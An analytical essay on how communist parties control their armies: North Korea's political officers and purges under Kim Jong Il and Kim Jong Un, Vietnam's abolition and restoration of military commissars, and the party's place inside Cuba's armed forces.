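No other corps is known to have followed the Sixth, though hunger was widespread. The usual explanation starts with military-first politics, or *songun*, under which Kim Jong Il gave the army first claim on resources and held it up as a model for society. *A Study on the Breakdown of Discipline in the North Korean Army* (Lee, Chung and Lee, 2011) traces this policy to the fall of communism in Europe. North Korea's leaders believed that the Soviet and East European regimes would have survived if their armies had stood firm and put down the unrest by force. With the economy failing, the army was also the one large organisation that still carried out orders.

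Nakagawa shows that propagandists chose the official starting date of *songun*, 1 January 1995, afterwards, so the date is not good evidence that the policy was a response to the Sixth Corps. Kim Jong Il visited an anti-aircraft unit in Pyongyang that day. Newspapers wrote of "military-emphasis thought" in 1997, the name "military-first politics" became fixed only in June 1999, and the party paper gave the 1995 visit as the starting point in 2001. A few years later, the official histories moved the start of Kim's military-first leadership back to 1960, when he was 18.

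Kim Jong Il visited military units more often from 1995. Nakagawa's list contains only four visits between 1990 and April 1994, three of them with his father, Kim Il Sung, but ten for 1995 and nineteen for 1996. Kim Jong Il kept his father's old guerrilla comrades in senior posts and concentrated on political education and the army's status.

Kim Jong Il also spread rewards widely. Gause (2006), in *North Korean Civil-Military Trends*, counts more than 1,200 promotions of generals on 15 occasions before April 2006. Under Kim Il Sung, a single senior figure had tied the army to the leader. Kim Jong Il had many separate channels to his commanders, who competed for his attention. Gause thinks the generals gained something close to a veto on many issues, but that Kim still made the decisions. A general could get a lot by asking, and he would have had trouble finding out which colleagues might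 join him in taking more.

Fear made that search more dangerous. Daily NK claims that most North Koreans have heard of the Sixth Corps, and the stories include officers being burned to death in their headquarters. The details may be false, but a colonel elsewhere could not check them, and he knew that the corps no longer existed. He also could not easily build a network outside his unit, because North Koreans needed permission to travel between provinces and there was no independent party or union for soldiers to join. Even without the surveillance described earlier, soldiers would therefore have had few chances to organise.

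None of this required affection for Kim Jong Il. Colonel Choe, a defector whom The Independent quoted during the food shortages, said that Kim gave senior officers mansions and foreign limousines, but that many of them "pretend to be obedient to him, but harbour a secret animosity." He also claimed that generals had attempted a coup in 1992 and that Kim had no firm power over the military. A defector has reasons to describe the regime he left as shaky, and that last judgement looks poor, since Kim ruled until his death in 2011. But Choe may well have been right that many officers only pretended to be obedient.

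### Hunger, theft and desertion

The army had priority in food, but state supplies still fell short, and units had to find much of their own food and money. Lee and colleagues studied internal lecture texts and interviewed former soldiers, then surveyed 200 soldiers who had defected. Their evidence describes the army of the 2000s better than the army of 1995, but it is the most systematic available on how shortages affected soldiers.

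Of the 200 respondents, 57 per cent said that their units had been short of food and 30 per cent said they had not. On a scale from 1 to 5, where higher scores meant more of the behaviour, embezzlement of military supplies averaged 3.30, harm to civilians 3.28 and desertion 2.73. Embezzlement averaged 4.11 among units on the Chinese border, the kind of area where the Sixth Corps had been based. Food shortage averaged 5.00 among units along the Amnok River, though this probably means that very few respondents had served there.

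Hunger explains only part of the desertion. Soldiers deserted more often near the border with South Korea than near the Chinese border, even though the southern units had more to eat. But within the southern front, the hungrier eastern units had more deserters than the western ones. Lee and colleagues also blame service terms of around ten years.

The same respondents rated soldiers' loyalty to Kim Jong Il at 4.00. This is a high score from people who had fled the country, and it suggests that theft can be widespread in an army that is not close to revolt. However, the respondents could judge loyalty only by what their comrades said and did, and careless remarks were dangerous in their units. They said the overall effect of indiscipline was to gradually weaken loyalty and morale.

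Still, in a text printed in 1998 for army study sessions, Kim Jong Il warned that soldiers exposed to outside influences could change without noticing, and that the army might then fail as the Soviet army had. His own *songun* policy made the problem worse. Lee and colleagues argue that it gave soldiers privileges, brought them into closer contact with civilians and weakened the bodies that might have restrained them. Many soldiers came to treat farms and factories as things to live off.

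Soldiers can therefore be undisciplined and still obey the leader. A soldier who steals maize from a farmer does not threaten Kim Jong Il, and an officer who sells army fuel has an income to lose if the regime falls. Selling the fuel also gives the security officer grounds to arrest him at any time. The threat of arrest is weaker if the security officer takes a share of the money, as he may have done at Chongjin.

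## Who controls North Korea's political officers?

The party's Organization and Guidance Department (OGD) supervises the General Political Bureau (GPB), and Kim Jong Un supervises both. He has relied on inspections and frequent changes of leadership to control the GPB. Seven men have directed it since 2012, whereas his father kept Jo Myong Rok in the job from 1995 until Jo died in 2010. Even so, the same GPB department faced bribery allegations in 2017 and 2026.

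### The bureau Kim inherited

Before Jo, O Jin U was both GPB director and defence minister. Kim Jong Il split the posts when O died in 1995, which left the GPB stronger. According to 38 North's *Recent Changes in Kim Jong Un's High Command*, written around June 2018, the ministry was soon handling little more than paperwork, weapons orders and foreign contacts. The army's logistics department formally belonged to the ministry but was more closely aligned with the GPB. Outside supervision also lapsed. After a full inspection of the GPB in 1996, the OGD did not conduct another for 21 years. When Jo fell ill, he kept his title while a deputy ran the bureau.

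38 North estimated that the GPB had between 200,000 and 300,000 political officers. Its regional offices also had accountants, who set production quotas for the army's factories, fisheries and farms and audited their earnings and those of 36 to 50 military trading companies. A political officer could therefore ruin a commander's business or overlook its irregularities, and could demand payment for doing the latter.

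Kim Jong Un had worked with the GPB only since 2007, but he needed it when he took power. Between 2012 and 2015 he used its political officers, along with inspections and live-fire exercises, to bring the generals under his command. He also filled top security posts with its veterans, whom the analyst Ken Gause calls the "GPB Mafia". 38 North's *Personnel Adjustments at KPA General Political Bureau* suggests that this made the bureau's senior and middle ranks arrogant, and that by early 2017 they could have become a threat to Kim's authority, though it describes this case as speculative. It treats obstruction as more likely than a coup, with political officers carrying out Kim's policies slowly or not at all.

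### Party men take over

Kim Jong Un's first director of the General Political Bureau, Choe Ryong Hae, was a party official whose father had served in the same wartime brigade as Kim Il Sung. Choe took over in the spring of 2012. That July, Kim removed Ri Yong Ho, the chief of the General Staff, and state media cited illness. Nothing proves that Choe brought Ri down, but the timing helped Kim because he already had a party official in charge of the political officers when he dismissed the army's leading professional soldier.

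Hwang Pyong So, who replaced Choe in 2014, also came from the party, most likely from the OGD. In 2016, a party congress reduced the size of the Central Military Commission. Ahn reported in *N.Korean leadership changes indicate more party control* that the head of the Military Security Command was among those who lost their seats.

### The inspection of 2017

From July to November 2017 the Organization and Guidance Department (OGD) inspected the whole General Political Bureau (GPB). Some accounts claim that senior political officers had taken bribes for promotions, which 38 North calls likely. But the GPB does not decide officers' promotions. It sends its records to a separate Cadres' Bureau, which draws up its own list. The OGD and other bodies then negotiate over the names before Kim sees them. A political officer presumably could not guarantee a promotion to colonel, but could take a bribe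 for writing a good record.

The inspectors had other reasons to come. Boats linked to the army's fisheries had been drifting into Japanese waters, and sanctions may have pushed military companies to skim more from their earnings. The regime executed several political officers that autumn. In November Kim removed Hwang and put Son Chol Ju in charge of the organisation department, whose responsibilities included the finances.

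Foreign reports speculated that Hwang was in prison or doing manual labour. He reappeared in February 2018 as a deputy director of a party department, a job he had held before. 38 North infers that he had either helped expose his subordinates or accepted blame for managing them badly.

Kim Jong Gak, a respected commander in his late seventies, led the GPB for a few months, probably as a stopgap. Kim Su Gil, who had spent his earlier career in the bureau, replaced him in May 2018. Since 2014 Kim Su Gil had been party chief of Pyongyang, where he took over an organisation full of protégés of Jang Song Thaek, the uncle whom Kim Jong Un had executed. The GPB was the second recently purged organisation that Kim Jong Un had asked him to run.

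Kim changed the rest of the high command at about the same time. No Kwang Chol, who had run weapons production, replaced a GPB veteran as defence minister, and the General Staff reportedly got a new chief. A popular explanation was that Kim was moving generals who might resist a nuclear deal with Trump, but 38 North considers this a minor factor. Such changes take about 12 weeks on average, so Kim had probably decided on them months earlier.

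### Jong Kyong Thaek loses a star

By 2025 the GPB director was Jong Kyong Thaek, a former head of the civilian secret police. On 28 May that year the Central Military Commission discussed how to exercise "tight control and guidance" over the armed forces. Kim stressed the Central Committee's authority over the army. According to 38 North's *North Korea Reiterates Party's Precedence Over the Military* (2025), the commission also replaced six corps commanders and sent out new political commissars, and Jo Kyong Chol left the Military Security Command after 16 years.

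South Korea's unification ministry used photographs of an artillery contest the next day to work out that Jong had lost a rank, because he was wearing a colonel general's insignia instead of a general's. State media had not announced the demotion. Jong remained director, but 38 North could find no other director since the 1970s who had held so low a rank while in office.

The Korea Times' *N. Korea's Kim demotes director of military's general political bureau* connects the reshuffle with the partial capsizing of a new warship at its launch a week earlier. However, state media's account of the meeting did not mention the ship, and Jong had apparently been in trouble since February, when reports of Kim's visits to two military colleges left out Jong's name. Kim was probably dissatisfied with Jong's political work before the accident. By August 2026, Jong was a vice-chairman of the commission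 that had demoted him.

### The Pak Hui Chol case

The biggest known scandal in the GPB concerned the department that Son Chol Ju had taken over in 2017. Major General Pak Hui Chol ran the department from 2022 to 2026 and oversaw party life and personnel in both the GPB and the defence ministry. 38 North's *Changes in the KPA High Command*, from September 2026, reports that he built a network of associates who sold administrative posts in both bodies and swindled the state out of money and materials. It calls this a "shadow hierarchy", though not a direct challenge to Kim.

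State media accused Pak of giving important posts to people who served him and paid him, according to an AFP report relayed in Digi24's *Un înalt oficial din Coreea de Nord a fost demis*. This had supposedly hindered the party's "monolithic leadership system", under which everyone owes obedience to the leader. Kim called it a political crime.

According to the Russian state outlet Vesti, the Central Military Commission investigated Pak's case in late June. A Central Committee meeting then removed him from the leadership and sent the case to court. On 10 July Kim denounced him at a joint meeting of party, government and army. By then the Supreme Court had sentenced him, but the sentence is secret. *A purge among North Korean generals* (Park, 2026) quotes Yang Moo-jin, a South Korean academic, who took the publicity as a warning to other leaders that they were under constant surveillance.

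Nobody outside the regime has confirmed the charges, and Pak had no chance to answer them in public. Officials may have exaggerated his greed or blamed him for other people's thefts. They are less likely to have invented the whole affair, because accusing him meant admitting that the office responsible for the army's loyalty had been selling jobs for four years.

At the June meeting Kim also dismissed the OGD's director, Kim Jae Ryong, after only four months, and brought back his predecessor, Jo Yong Won. 38 North's *Consolidating Kim's Rule* (2026) concludes that Kim Jae Ryong was probably dismissed for poor supervision of the GPB. But it also reports that Jo had led the OGD from June 2022 until early 2026, which covers most of Pak's time in office. If poor supervision was the reason, Jo was much more to blame. Kim evidently cared more about having Jo beside him than about assigning responsibility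 fairly.

### The August 2026 meeting

On 29 August the Central Military Commission met again and moved several senior men. The official list, in Xinhua's *DPRK ruling party convenes key military meeting* (2026), includes these changes:

- Kim Song Gi, director of the GPB, became defence minister.
- No Kwang Chol, the outgoing minister, became first vice-director of the party's Munitions Industry Department.
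- Yu Kwang U, head of the Military Security Command, became first vice-director of the GPB.
- Om Ju Ho, political commissar of the air force, took over the Military Security Command.
- Pak Jong Chon, an adviser to the defence ministry, became a vice-chairman of the commission, a post he had lost in February.

The scandal may also have led to No's removal. Kim Yeol-su, a South Korean military analyst, told Voice of America's Korean service that Kim Jong Un had been too angry about the corruption to keep No in his post. As minister, No was responsible for the money and supplies that Pak's group had stolen.

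It is unclear whether Kim Song Gi still directs the GPB. 38 North thinks he holds both posts, which nobody has done since O Jin U. The Institute for the Study of War calls him the GPB's former director. At the end of October the South Korean broadcaster SBS described the post as vacant because state media had named no successor. The official list is consistent with either account. If he holds both posts, Kim Jong Un has reunited, perhaps temporarily, the two jobs his father split in 1995. If he doesn't, Yu, who was the army's chief secret policeman until August, is presumably running the political officers from day to day.

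The structural changes are harder to establish than the appointments. State media mentioned only "a series of structural reorganization plans". 38 North infers that the commission changed the relations among the defence ministry, the GPB, the Military Security Command and a party department for political guidance of the military. It thinks political officers probably now answer to more than one department, which would weaken the OGD's control over the GPB. It also expects the commission's two vice-chairmen to divide the work, with Jong handling political compliance and Pak Jong Chon handling modernisation and operations. Jo's return to the OGD could just as easily mean closer supervision of the GPB, though 38 North argues that Kim brought him back to manage the transition. No published document confirms either reading.

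### Directors since 2010

The years for Choe and Kwon, and for the start of Jong's term, are the ones usually given. Kim Song Gi's starting date is unclear, but he was in office by July 2026.

| Director | Tenure | Fate |
|---|---|---|
| Jo Myong Rok | 1995–2010 | Died in office; the post then apparently stayed vacant until 2012 |
| Choe Ryong Hae | 2012–14 | Later chaired the Supreme People's Assembly's standing committee; lost his Central Committee seat in February 2026 |
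| Hwang Pyong So | 2014–17 | Fell after the OGD's inspection; back in a party department by February 2018 |
| Kim Jong Gak | Late 2017 or early 2018 to May 2018 | Made way for Kim Su Gil; probably an interim appointment |
| Kim Su Gil | 2018–21 | Replaced; reason unclear |
| Kwon Yong Jin | 2021–22 | Replaced; reason unclear |
| Jong Kyong Thaek | 2022 to 2025 or 2026 | Lost a rank in May 2025; vice-chairman of the Central Military Commission by August 2026 |
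| Kim Song Gi | By July 2026 to August 2026 or later | Became defence minister; may still lead the GPB |

Choe's later fall may have been harsher than the table suggests. North Korea Leadership Watch's *Party Congress Drinks Last of the Summer Wine* calls it highly probable that the regime confiscated his assets and broke up his network, but gives no direct evidence.

### What the controls do

Outside inspections can reveal what a political officer has hidden from his superiors, but they tend to come late. The GPB went 21 years without a full inspection. Pak's scheme began about five years after the 2017 inspection and ran for four years before the commission acted.

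A disgraced official has a reason to accept removal without resisting, because he may later return to office. Hwang, Jong and Pak Jong Chon regained important posts, and SBS reports that Kim Jae Ryong had resurfaced by late October as first vice-director of an unnamed party department. Lower-ranking men have less hope of returning, as the executions of 2017 show.

Short tenures make it harder for a director to build a following. They may also leave him dependent on subordinates who know the files. Pak kept his post for about four years, during which both the GPB and the OGD got new heads. He would have known better than either newcomer who owed his job to whom, so rotation at the top may have helped him.

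Kim also moves men between the political and security chains. Yu's transfer puts an experienced investigator inside a bureau that, according to Kim Dong Su, his agents were not allowed to watch. Voice of America describes the two organisations as rivals and interprets the swap as a way to make them compete to prove their loyalty. But officers who move between them also make friends in both. Such transfers had happened before, according to 38 North, and they did not stop Pak.

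### A strong party or a distrustful leader?

In 2018, 38 North argued that the purge of the GPB proved Kim's strength, because a weak leader could not have survived the reaction to auditing and executing members of such a powerful body. Kim has since replaced directors, ministers and security chiefs without visible resistance, which supports this argument. But this shows only that he can remove overseers, and he may still distrust them.

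The party as an institution probably does not deserve the credit either. If it were good at disciplining its agents, the OGD should have caught Pak early. Instead, the commission that Kim chairs investigated Pak, and the OGD's director lost his job.

The other reading is that Kim cannot trust any overseer for long. The turnover supports this reading, but the directors' later careers do not entirely fit it. Kim would probably not have made Jong a vice-chairman of the Central Military Commission if he had thought him disloyal. He seems to regard the GPB directorship as dangerous whoever holds it, and to want nobody to stay in it long enough to become indispensable.

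This probably protects him better against a plot than against corruption. Experts who spoke to Voice of America doubted that the August changes would stop the bribery, because army units cannot live on what the state gives them. A source in Hyesan, on the Chinese border, told Daily NK that officials are careful after a scandal but later resume their old habits, and that harsher punishment only raises the price of a bribe. This is a single anonymous source describing officials in general, but the GPB's organisation department has behaved in much the same way.

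On 29 October, South Korea's intelligence service told parliament that the campaign had spread from the army to the party and cabinet. It also named the people Kim relies on most: his sister Kim Yo Jong, the foreign minister Choe Son Hui, Jo Yong Won and Pak Jong Chon. Kim had moved Jo and Pak out of key posts earlier in the year, then brought them back within about six months.

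## Why did Vietnam abolish its political commissars and then restore them?

Kim Jong Un controls his political officers by replacing the people in charge of them, while Vietnam's Communist Party has more often changed the officers' role. In December 1982 its Politburo, the party's top leadership body, replaced the army's commissars with deputies who worked under a single commander. In July 2005 it brought the commissars back.

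The two main official histories of these changes come from the defence ministry's Political Academy, so political officers are judging the importance of their own profession. The histories are still useful because they summarise what the party decided each time and describe what went wrong with most of the systems.

### The wartime system

The party tried several arrangements during its war against France. In May 1946 Ho Chi Minh, the country's president, approved an order that put political officers in units from the platoon up to the military zone. He wanted them to look after soldiers' daily lives as well as their opinions. According to *Sự phát triển tư duy, lý luận về cơ chế Đảng lãnh* (Nguyễn, 2023), the political officer and the commander had equal powers. By September 1947 the party's military leaders had concluded that the two men were holding back out of deference to each other,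 and that command easily broke down when they disagreed.

In October 1948 the party went to the other extreme, dissolving the army's party committees down to the battalion and giving commissars the final say. Commissars handled military, financial and political questions, but took command in battle only if the commander was absent, according to National Defence Journal's *Lenin's thought on political commissar regime and its practice in building Vietnam* (2017). This system suited small, scattered units better than the divisions Vietnam was forming by 1950. Units in that year's Border Campaign, an offensive against French posts near China, set up party organisations again while the 1948 rules were still in force.

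In May 1952 the Central Committee restored the party committees throughout the main forces. From then on, as the army's commander-in-chief, Vo Nguyen Giap, explained in July, a unit's committee was to decide policies and plans, and the commander and commissar were each to carry out his share. Before a regiment attacked a French post, for example, its committee would approve the plan, the commissar would prepare the men, and the commander would direct the assault. Neither official history mentions a second signature on orders, so the party's power over operations seems to have rested on the committee's vote.

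Vietnam fought France and then the United States under this system, which lasted thirty years. Nguyễn nevertheless admits that some committees did the commander's work, and that some leaders used the committee to avoid responsibility or fought over credit and blame. This criticism is probably accurate, because he has little reason to invent faults in a system that the party credits with two victories.

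### One commander, 1982

By 1982 Vietnam's armed forces were much larger and more heavily armed. They had been occupying Cambodia for more than three years and had fought a border war with China in 1979. The CIA's *Vietnam* (1984) describes a reorganisation that began in 1978 and accelerated after the Chinese attack. With Soviet help, the army simplified its command system and organised its elite forces along Soviet lines.

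The Politburo justified the abolition in Resolution 07 of 15 December 1982, arguing that modern combat required commanders to act decisively and on time, and that the party's officers had matured enough for it to trust them with more authority. Soviet leaders had argued much the same when they abolished their own commissars in 1942.

Besides demoting the commissars, the resolution abolished party committees at division level and above, leaving party organisations only in regiments and units at a similar level. A full-time secretary ran the regiment's committee under the direction of the deputy commander for politics, who was subordinate to the commander. The Politburo also created a Military Council and a Political Council to provide some collective leadership, but division commanders no longer had a party committee that could reject their plans.

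The Soviet army was the obvious model, since it had used political deputies for forty years. China's army still had commissars, but after 1979 Vietnam had good reason to follow its Soviet ally rather than China, its enemy. Neither motive appears in the official histories, so this is an inference from the timing and from the wider reorganisation that the CIA described.

### The committees return first

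The new system lasted less than three years. In Resolution 27 of 4 July 1985, the Politburo restored the party committees and put commanders back under their leadership. It abolished the two councils and gave regiments back their political sections. The deputy commander for politics was supposed to serve as secretary of the party committee, but did not regain the title of commissar.

Nguyễn says that the party's leadership, political work and the army's combat strength had all weakened under the 1982 system, but he gives no examples or figures. The claim about combat strength is doubtful, because Vietnamese troops overran the main resistance camps along Cambodia's border with Thailand in the dry season of 1984–85. The claim that the party had lost influence in the divisions is more plausible, since it had abolished the committees it used to exercise that influence.

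Under the correction of 1985, a deputy took orders from his commander but also chaired the committee that the commander had to obey. If a regiment's commander ordered his deputy to cancel political classes to make time for shooting practice, the deputy could put the question to the committee and have it overrule the commander. Nguyễn calls the relationship unclear and partly contradictory. He doesn't explain the contradiction, but this is probably what he means.

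The party tightened its control again when communist rule collapsed in Europe. Hervouet and Thayer (2001) report in *Armée et Parti au Viêt-Nam* that the 1991 party congress moved away from single command and wrote "absolute and direct" party control of the armed forces into the party's statutes. The 1992 constitution also required the forces to be ready to defend the socialist regime. Nguyễn does not treat 1991 as a turning point, and in his account the political deputies remained until 2005. The congress therefore probably limited commanders' independence without restoring the commissars.

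The Politburo restored political commissars in Resolution 51 of 20 July 2005, which combined single command with a commissar system. The commander still directs military operations. The commissar handles party and political work and is no longer the commander's deputy. Both must obey the party committee. In battalions and companies, political officers with a lower title do the same job. In November 2005 the army's party leadership issued Resolution 513 to implement the change.

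The table follows Nguyễn's summaries. The word "usually" marks common practice, which may not have been a written rule.

| Decision | Party committees in the army | Political officer | Committee chaired by | Who answered for the unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1948 | Abolished down to the battalion | Commissar with the final say | No committee | Mainly the commissar |
| 1952 | Restored | Commissar beside the commander | Usually the commissar | Both, each for his own work |
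| 1982 | Only in regiments and their equivalents | Deputy commander | Full-time secretary directed by the deputy | Commander |
| 1985 | Restored at higher levels | Deputy commander | Deputy commander | Commander, under the committee |
| 2005 | Kept at all levels | Commissar beside the commander | Usually the commissar | Commander for operations, commissar for political work |

### Why bring the commissars back in 2005?

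The Soviet collapse, which official writers like to cite, helps explain what Vietnam did in 1991, but it can't explain the correction of 1985, and by 2005 it was fourteen years in the past. In National Defence Journal, Senior Colonel Nguyen Huu Luan claims that Soviet leaders abandoned the commissar system in the late 1980s and early 1990s, and that this was one of the critical mistakes that brought down the Soviet Union. This is poor history, because the Soviet Union abolished its commissars in 1942, won most of its war against Germany without them, and then kept political deputies for almost fifty years. At the end it gave up the party's control of the army, which was a larger change than abolishing commissars.

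A related fear, of a "national army" independent of the party, had lasted longer. Le (2021) describes how party officials often attack the idea as a plot by hostile forces. They had some reason to worry about their own officers. At the 1996 party congress, Defence Minister Doan Khue spoke of the army acting "jointly" with the party, and Hervouet and Thayer found that references to the army's subordination had become much less frequent. They thought the army was starting to look like the party's partner. In an overview of the army's political role, Carlyle Thayer also finds growing professionalism and institutional autonomy, though he thinks the army's influence on national politics has declined.

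The generation that fought France had run the party and the army together. By 2005, officers who had joined after reunification in 1975 were reaching senior posts, and the party had less reason to take their loyalty for granted. None of the official accounts gives this as a reason, but it would explain why the party worried about control even though there was no known mutiny or plot.

Political officers also stood to gain, because Resolution 51 improved their career prospects by making them the commanders' equals instead of their deputies. But the General Department of Politics, which runs political work in the army, seems to have been badly placed to force the change through. According to Le, the only soldier elected to the Politburo in 2001 was the defence minister, Pham Van Tra. The department's head in 1982, Chu Huy Man, belonged to the Politburo that abolished the commissars that year.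 If the department's influence had decided the matter, the party would probably have kept the commissars in 1982 and had less reason to restore them in 2005. The department could still have lobbied through the party's military committee, so its interests may have contributed to the decision.

The most likely explanation is that the 1985 arrangement worked badly and that the party's fear of a "national army" determined how it was fixed. The Politburo could have removed the contradiction more simply by making the commander secretary of his own party committee, but that would have put military and party authority in the same hands, so it promoted the deputy instead.

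### Did the army need commissars?

Vietnam had no known coup attempt under the commissars or between 1982 and 2005, when it did without them, so the absence of coups can't show which system was safer.

Twenty-two years without a coup attempt are also weaker evidence than they seem that removing the commissars was safe. If the removal had created a 3 per cent chance of an attempt each year, independent of other years, the chance of 22 years without one would be 0.97 to the power of 22, or about 51 per cent. At 10 per cent a year, it would be about 10 per cent. Vietnam's record therefore makes a very high risk unlikely, but it is consistent with a risk of 3 per cent a year, which would worry any ruler.

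The years around 1990 are more informative because officers had reasons to be angry. In 1987 the Politburo decided to leave Cambodia and cut the army. Hervouet and Thayer put the planned reduction by the end of 1990 at 600,000 people, including 100,000 officers, from a force of 1.26 million. Some of those discharged went to work in the Soviet Union and Eastern Europe, whose governments had invited them but soon fell. The army was losing nearly half its members and its main foreign patron, and it had deputies instead of commissars, but it still did not move against the party.

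The army also had party committees, which the Politburo had restored two years before it ordered the cuts, so any comparison of the periods with and without commissars has to account for them. The party went more than 22 years without the commissar title but less than three without the higher committees. Hervouet and Thayer wrote in 2001, when political officers were still deputies, that these officers' power had always exceeded their rank. The return of the commissars in 2005 may therefore have changed less in a regiment than the new title implied.

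The army might also have stayed loyal for other reasons. Soldiers sat in the party's leading bodies, and the army had its own businesses. Until 1989, many units were busy in Cambodia or on the Chinese border. If McMahon and Slantchev's model is right, a serious foreign threat also made seizing power in Hanoi less attractive.

Commissars might be more useful when a government orders soldiers to act against civilians. The American scholar Zachary Abuza wrote that a decree from the late 1980s or early 1990s, which he calls CP-89, authorised the army to put down peasant uprisings, and that the army was clearly uncomfortable with the role. Thayer (2021), in *Vietnam People's Army's 'Double Duty' (nhiệm vụ kép)*, finds this questionable and suspects that "CP-89" is only a fragment of a document's name, meaning "Government, 1989". If Abuza were right, the case would be a rare test of the army's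 obedience without commissars, but it is too uncertain to be evidence for or against their usefulness.

The army's next large domestic task, with commissars back in place, was much easier. In August 2021 it went into Ho Chi Minh City to enforce a Covid lockdown and deliver food, and it returned to barracks after the authorities lifted the restrictions on 1 October. Thayer sees no sign that the public was close to revolt, so the deployment does not show how commissars would perform if soldiers had to fire on a crowd.

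Vietnam's experience suggests that a communist party can do without commissars if it keeps party committees and political deputies in the army. Vietnam's army always had some political officers, so its experience is little evidence about an army with none.

### Political generals in the leadership

The General Department of Politics now both teaches doctrine and supervises what soldiers think. National Defence Journal's *General Department of Politics of the Vietnam People's Army and Party's communication* (2024) describes political work before each task and a 2022 statute on managing troops' ideology and public opinion in the army. It also calls on the army to keep carrying out Resolutions 51 and 513. This may be routine exhortation, but the party clearly has no plans to go back to deputies. In October 2025 the party's general secretary, To Lam, called its absolute and direct leadership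 of the army an immutable principle, according to Dai Bieu Nhan Dan, the National Assembly's newspaper. He also heads the Central Military Commission, although he made his career in the police.

The department's head can compete for the highest posts. In 2016 Ngo Xuan Lich, then its head, beat the chief of the General Staff to a Politburo seat and became defence minister. His successor at the department, Luong Cuong, also seemed well placed to become minister in 2021. Le reports that senior officers wanted a commander this time, because Lich had been a political general. The party exempted Phan Van Giang, the chief of the General Staff, from the age limit, put both him and Cuong in the Politburo, and made Giang minister.

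*If Vietnam's Military Has Grown in Influence, Why Has Defence Expenditure Declined?* (Thayer, 2021) makes this look less like a fight, citing other sources who say Cuong told congress delegates he did not want the ministry. Both versions can be true, since a candidate who expects to lose may prefer to withdraw. Cuong's career did not suffer. A former political officer, he became state president in October 2024, which gave him the formal power to appoint the head of his old department.

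Le and Thayer also disagree about what such promotions mean for the army. Le counts 23 soldiers among the full members elected to the Central Committee in 2021 (12.8 per cent), up from 18 in 2011. He calls them the largest voting bloc and attributes the army's growing influence to tension with China in the South China Sea and to the success of its companies. Thayer replies that provincial and city officials form a much larger group. He adds that the army may owe some of its seats to its daily contact with the provinces, which supply most of the congress delegates who elect the committee.

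Thayer is right about the bloc if provincial officials count as one, though they may have less in common than generals do. He also argues well against using seats to measure influence. The Australian figures he uses show defence spending falling from 2.0 per cent of national output in 2016 to 1.4 per cent in 2019, while the army had more seats than before. Vietnam's own figures, which Le cites, are higher but also show a fall between 2016 and 2018. Both series may miss arms purchases outside the budget. Even so, the extra seats do not seem to have brought the army more money.

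Political generals in particular are poor evidence that the military has power over the party, because their careers depend on enforcing the party's decisions and some of them move into its civilian apparatus. *Politburo decisions on personnel work announced* (Thuy Dung, 2025) reports that in November 2025 the Politburo made the department's head, Trinh Van Quyet, chairman of the party commission for communication, education and mass mobilisation. The new job involved much of the same work he had been doing for the army, but for the whole country.

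In the communes, the lowest level of local government, a civilian serves as political officer. The militia law of 2019 gives that post in each commune's military command to the commune's party secretary. Lao Dong's *Report deadline for Politburo on project to bring military officers to commune* describes the Politburo's Conclusion 228, which approved adding army officers to these commands. Vietnam had abolished its districts in July 2025, so communes probably needed military skills that district commands used to provide.

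This could put a career officer beside a political officer who is a commune secretary and does not depend on the army for promotion. The career officer would find the secretary harder to win over than a fellow soldier, but the secretary would know less about military work and would also have a commune to run.

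## How does the Communist Party work inside Cuba's army?

Cuba's army is older than its Communist Party, and army officers did much to build the party in the ranks. They set it up so that party members could help a commander but, unlike the party committees in Vietnam's army, could not overrule him or even question his orders.

### An army without a party

*The Politics of Revolutionary Development* (LeoGrande, 1976) traces this arrangement to the way Fidel Castro's guerrillas won power. Their Rebel Army had only about 1,500 soldiers when the dictator Fulgencio Batista fell at the start of 1959, but his forces had collapsed as it advanced. The guerrilla commanders distrusted his civil service and governed through their own officers instead. The army drafted the land reform of May 1959 and presented it to the cabinet as already decided. Almost all of the 28 zone chiefs who carried it out were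 officers.

Castro's first attempt at a ruling party, in 1961, was probably the closest Cuba came to letting party men from outside the army decide officers' careers. It merged his own movement with a smaller revolutionary group and the old communist party, which had the most organising experience. Aníbal Escalante, an old communist, ran the new party and filled it with his former colleagues. The party also had veterans of the guerrilla war removed from army posts because their "political level" was supposedly too low. Castro toured the island to investigate and met more than a hundred commanders who had lost their jobs. In March 1962 he denounced Escalante, who left for Czechoslovakia.

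The next party grew slowly and took the name Communist Party of Cuba in October 1965. It had about 50,000 members that year, or half of one per cent of the population. In 1969 its members still made up less than one per cent of the population, while the average for ruling communist parties was seven per cent. Only 21 per cent of its members had a sixth-grade education in 1967, while officers spent years in preparatory schools and military academies. The party therefore had few people it could have sent as civilian commissars, even if Castro had wanted them.

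### From instructors to party cells

According to the essay *From Fidelismo to Raulismo*, the regime trained political officers called "revolutionary instructors" for the armed forces in the early 1960s, but commanders neutralised them. The commanders were party leaders themselves, and the instructors depended on their goodwill and ended up rallying support for them. The regime had dropped this commissar-like system by the mid-1960s.

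The regime kept its political instructors but gave up any idea that they might share command. LeoGrande found that political instructors from the Revolutionary Armed Forces (FAR) staffed the commissions that built the party in the army. Twenty years later, Rudolph (1985), in *Cuba, a country study*, still described party political officers who held military rank and taught Marxism-Leninism during basic training.

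Party-building in the FAR began in December 1963 and took three years. This fits elTOQUE's *Cuba's Military Might and the Crisis in Venezuela*, which dates the party's formal organisation there to 1966. The instructors took a course, consulted specialists from other socialist countries and practised in civilian workplaces. They then set up branches in one unit of the Western Army and met to discuss the results. After that they worked through one army at a time so that senior leaders could follow each step.

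In civilian workplaces, workers nominated "exemplary" colleagues, a commission interviewed the nominees, and 70 per cent of their co-workers had to approve each new member. The FAR adopted this procedure but made it safer for officers. Soldiers, corporals and sergeants met separately to nominate candidates, so a private could not criticise his sergeant in front of the platoon. Officers needed no nomination, since their rank supposedly showed that they would make good communists. Two higher commissions reviewed each decision, and the soldiers were only told the result. The ministry's senior political officials made the final decision.

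As a result, officers made up nearly 70 per cent of the party's members in the armed forces. LeoGrande estimates that about a fifth of all party members were in the FAR in both 1965 and 1975. That implies roughly 10,000 military members in 1965 and almost 40,000 in 1975.

### What a party cell may criticise

The table follows LeoGrande's description of the system in the mid-1960s, which he thought was still largely in force in 1976.

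| Level | Party body | Who belongs | Part of the military command? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministry | Political Directorate | Its chief is a vice-minister and sits on the General Staff | Yes |
| Army, division, brigade | Political section | Members whom the party's national military commission appoints | Yes |
| Battalion | Party bureau | Members whom the battalion's party members elect by secret ballot, plus the commander if he belongs to the party | No |
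| Smaller units | Party cell, or nucleus | All party members in the unit, whatever their rank | No |

The party cells and bureaus were supposed to help the commander carry out his tasks. He could suggest how, but he could not direct their party work, and they could not give him orders. He also could not be the bureau's general secretary, though a secretary would have needed courage to ignore his suggestions.

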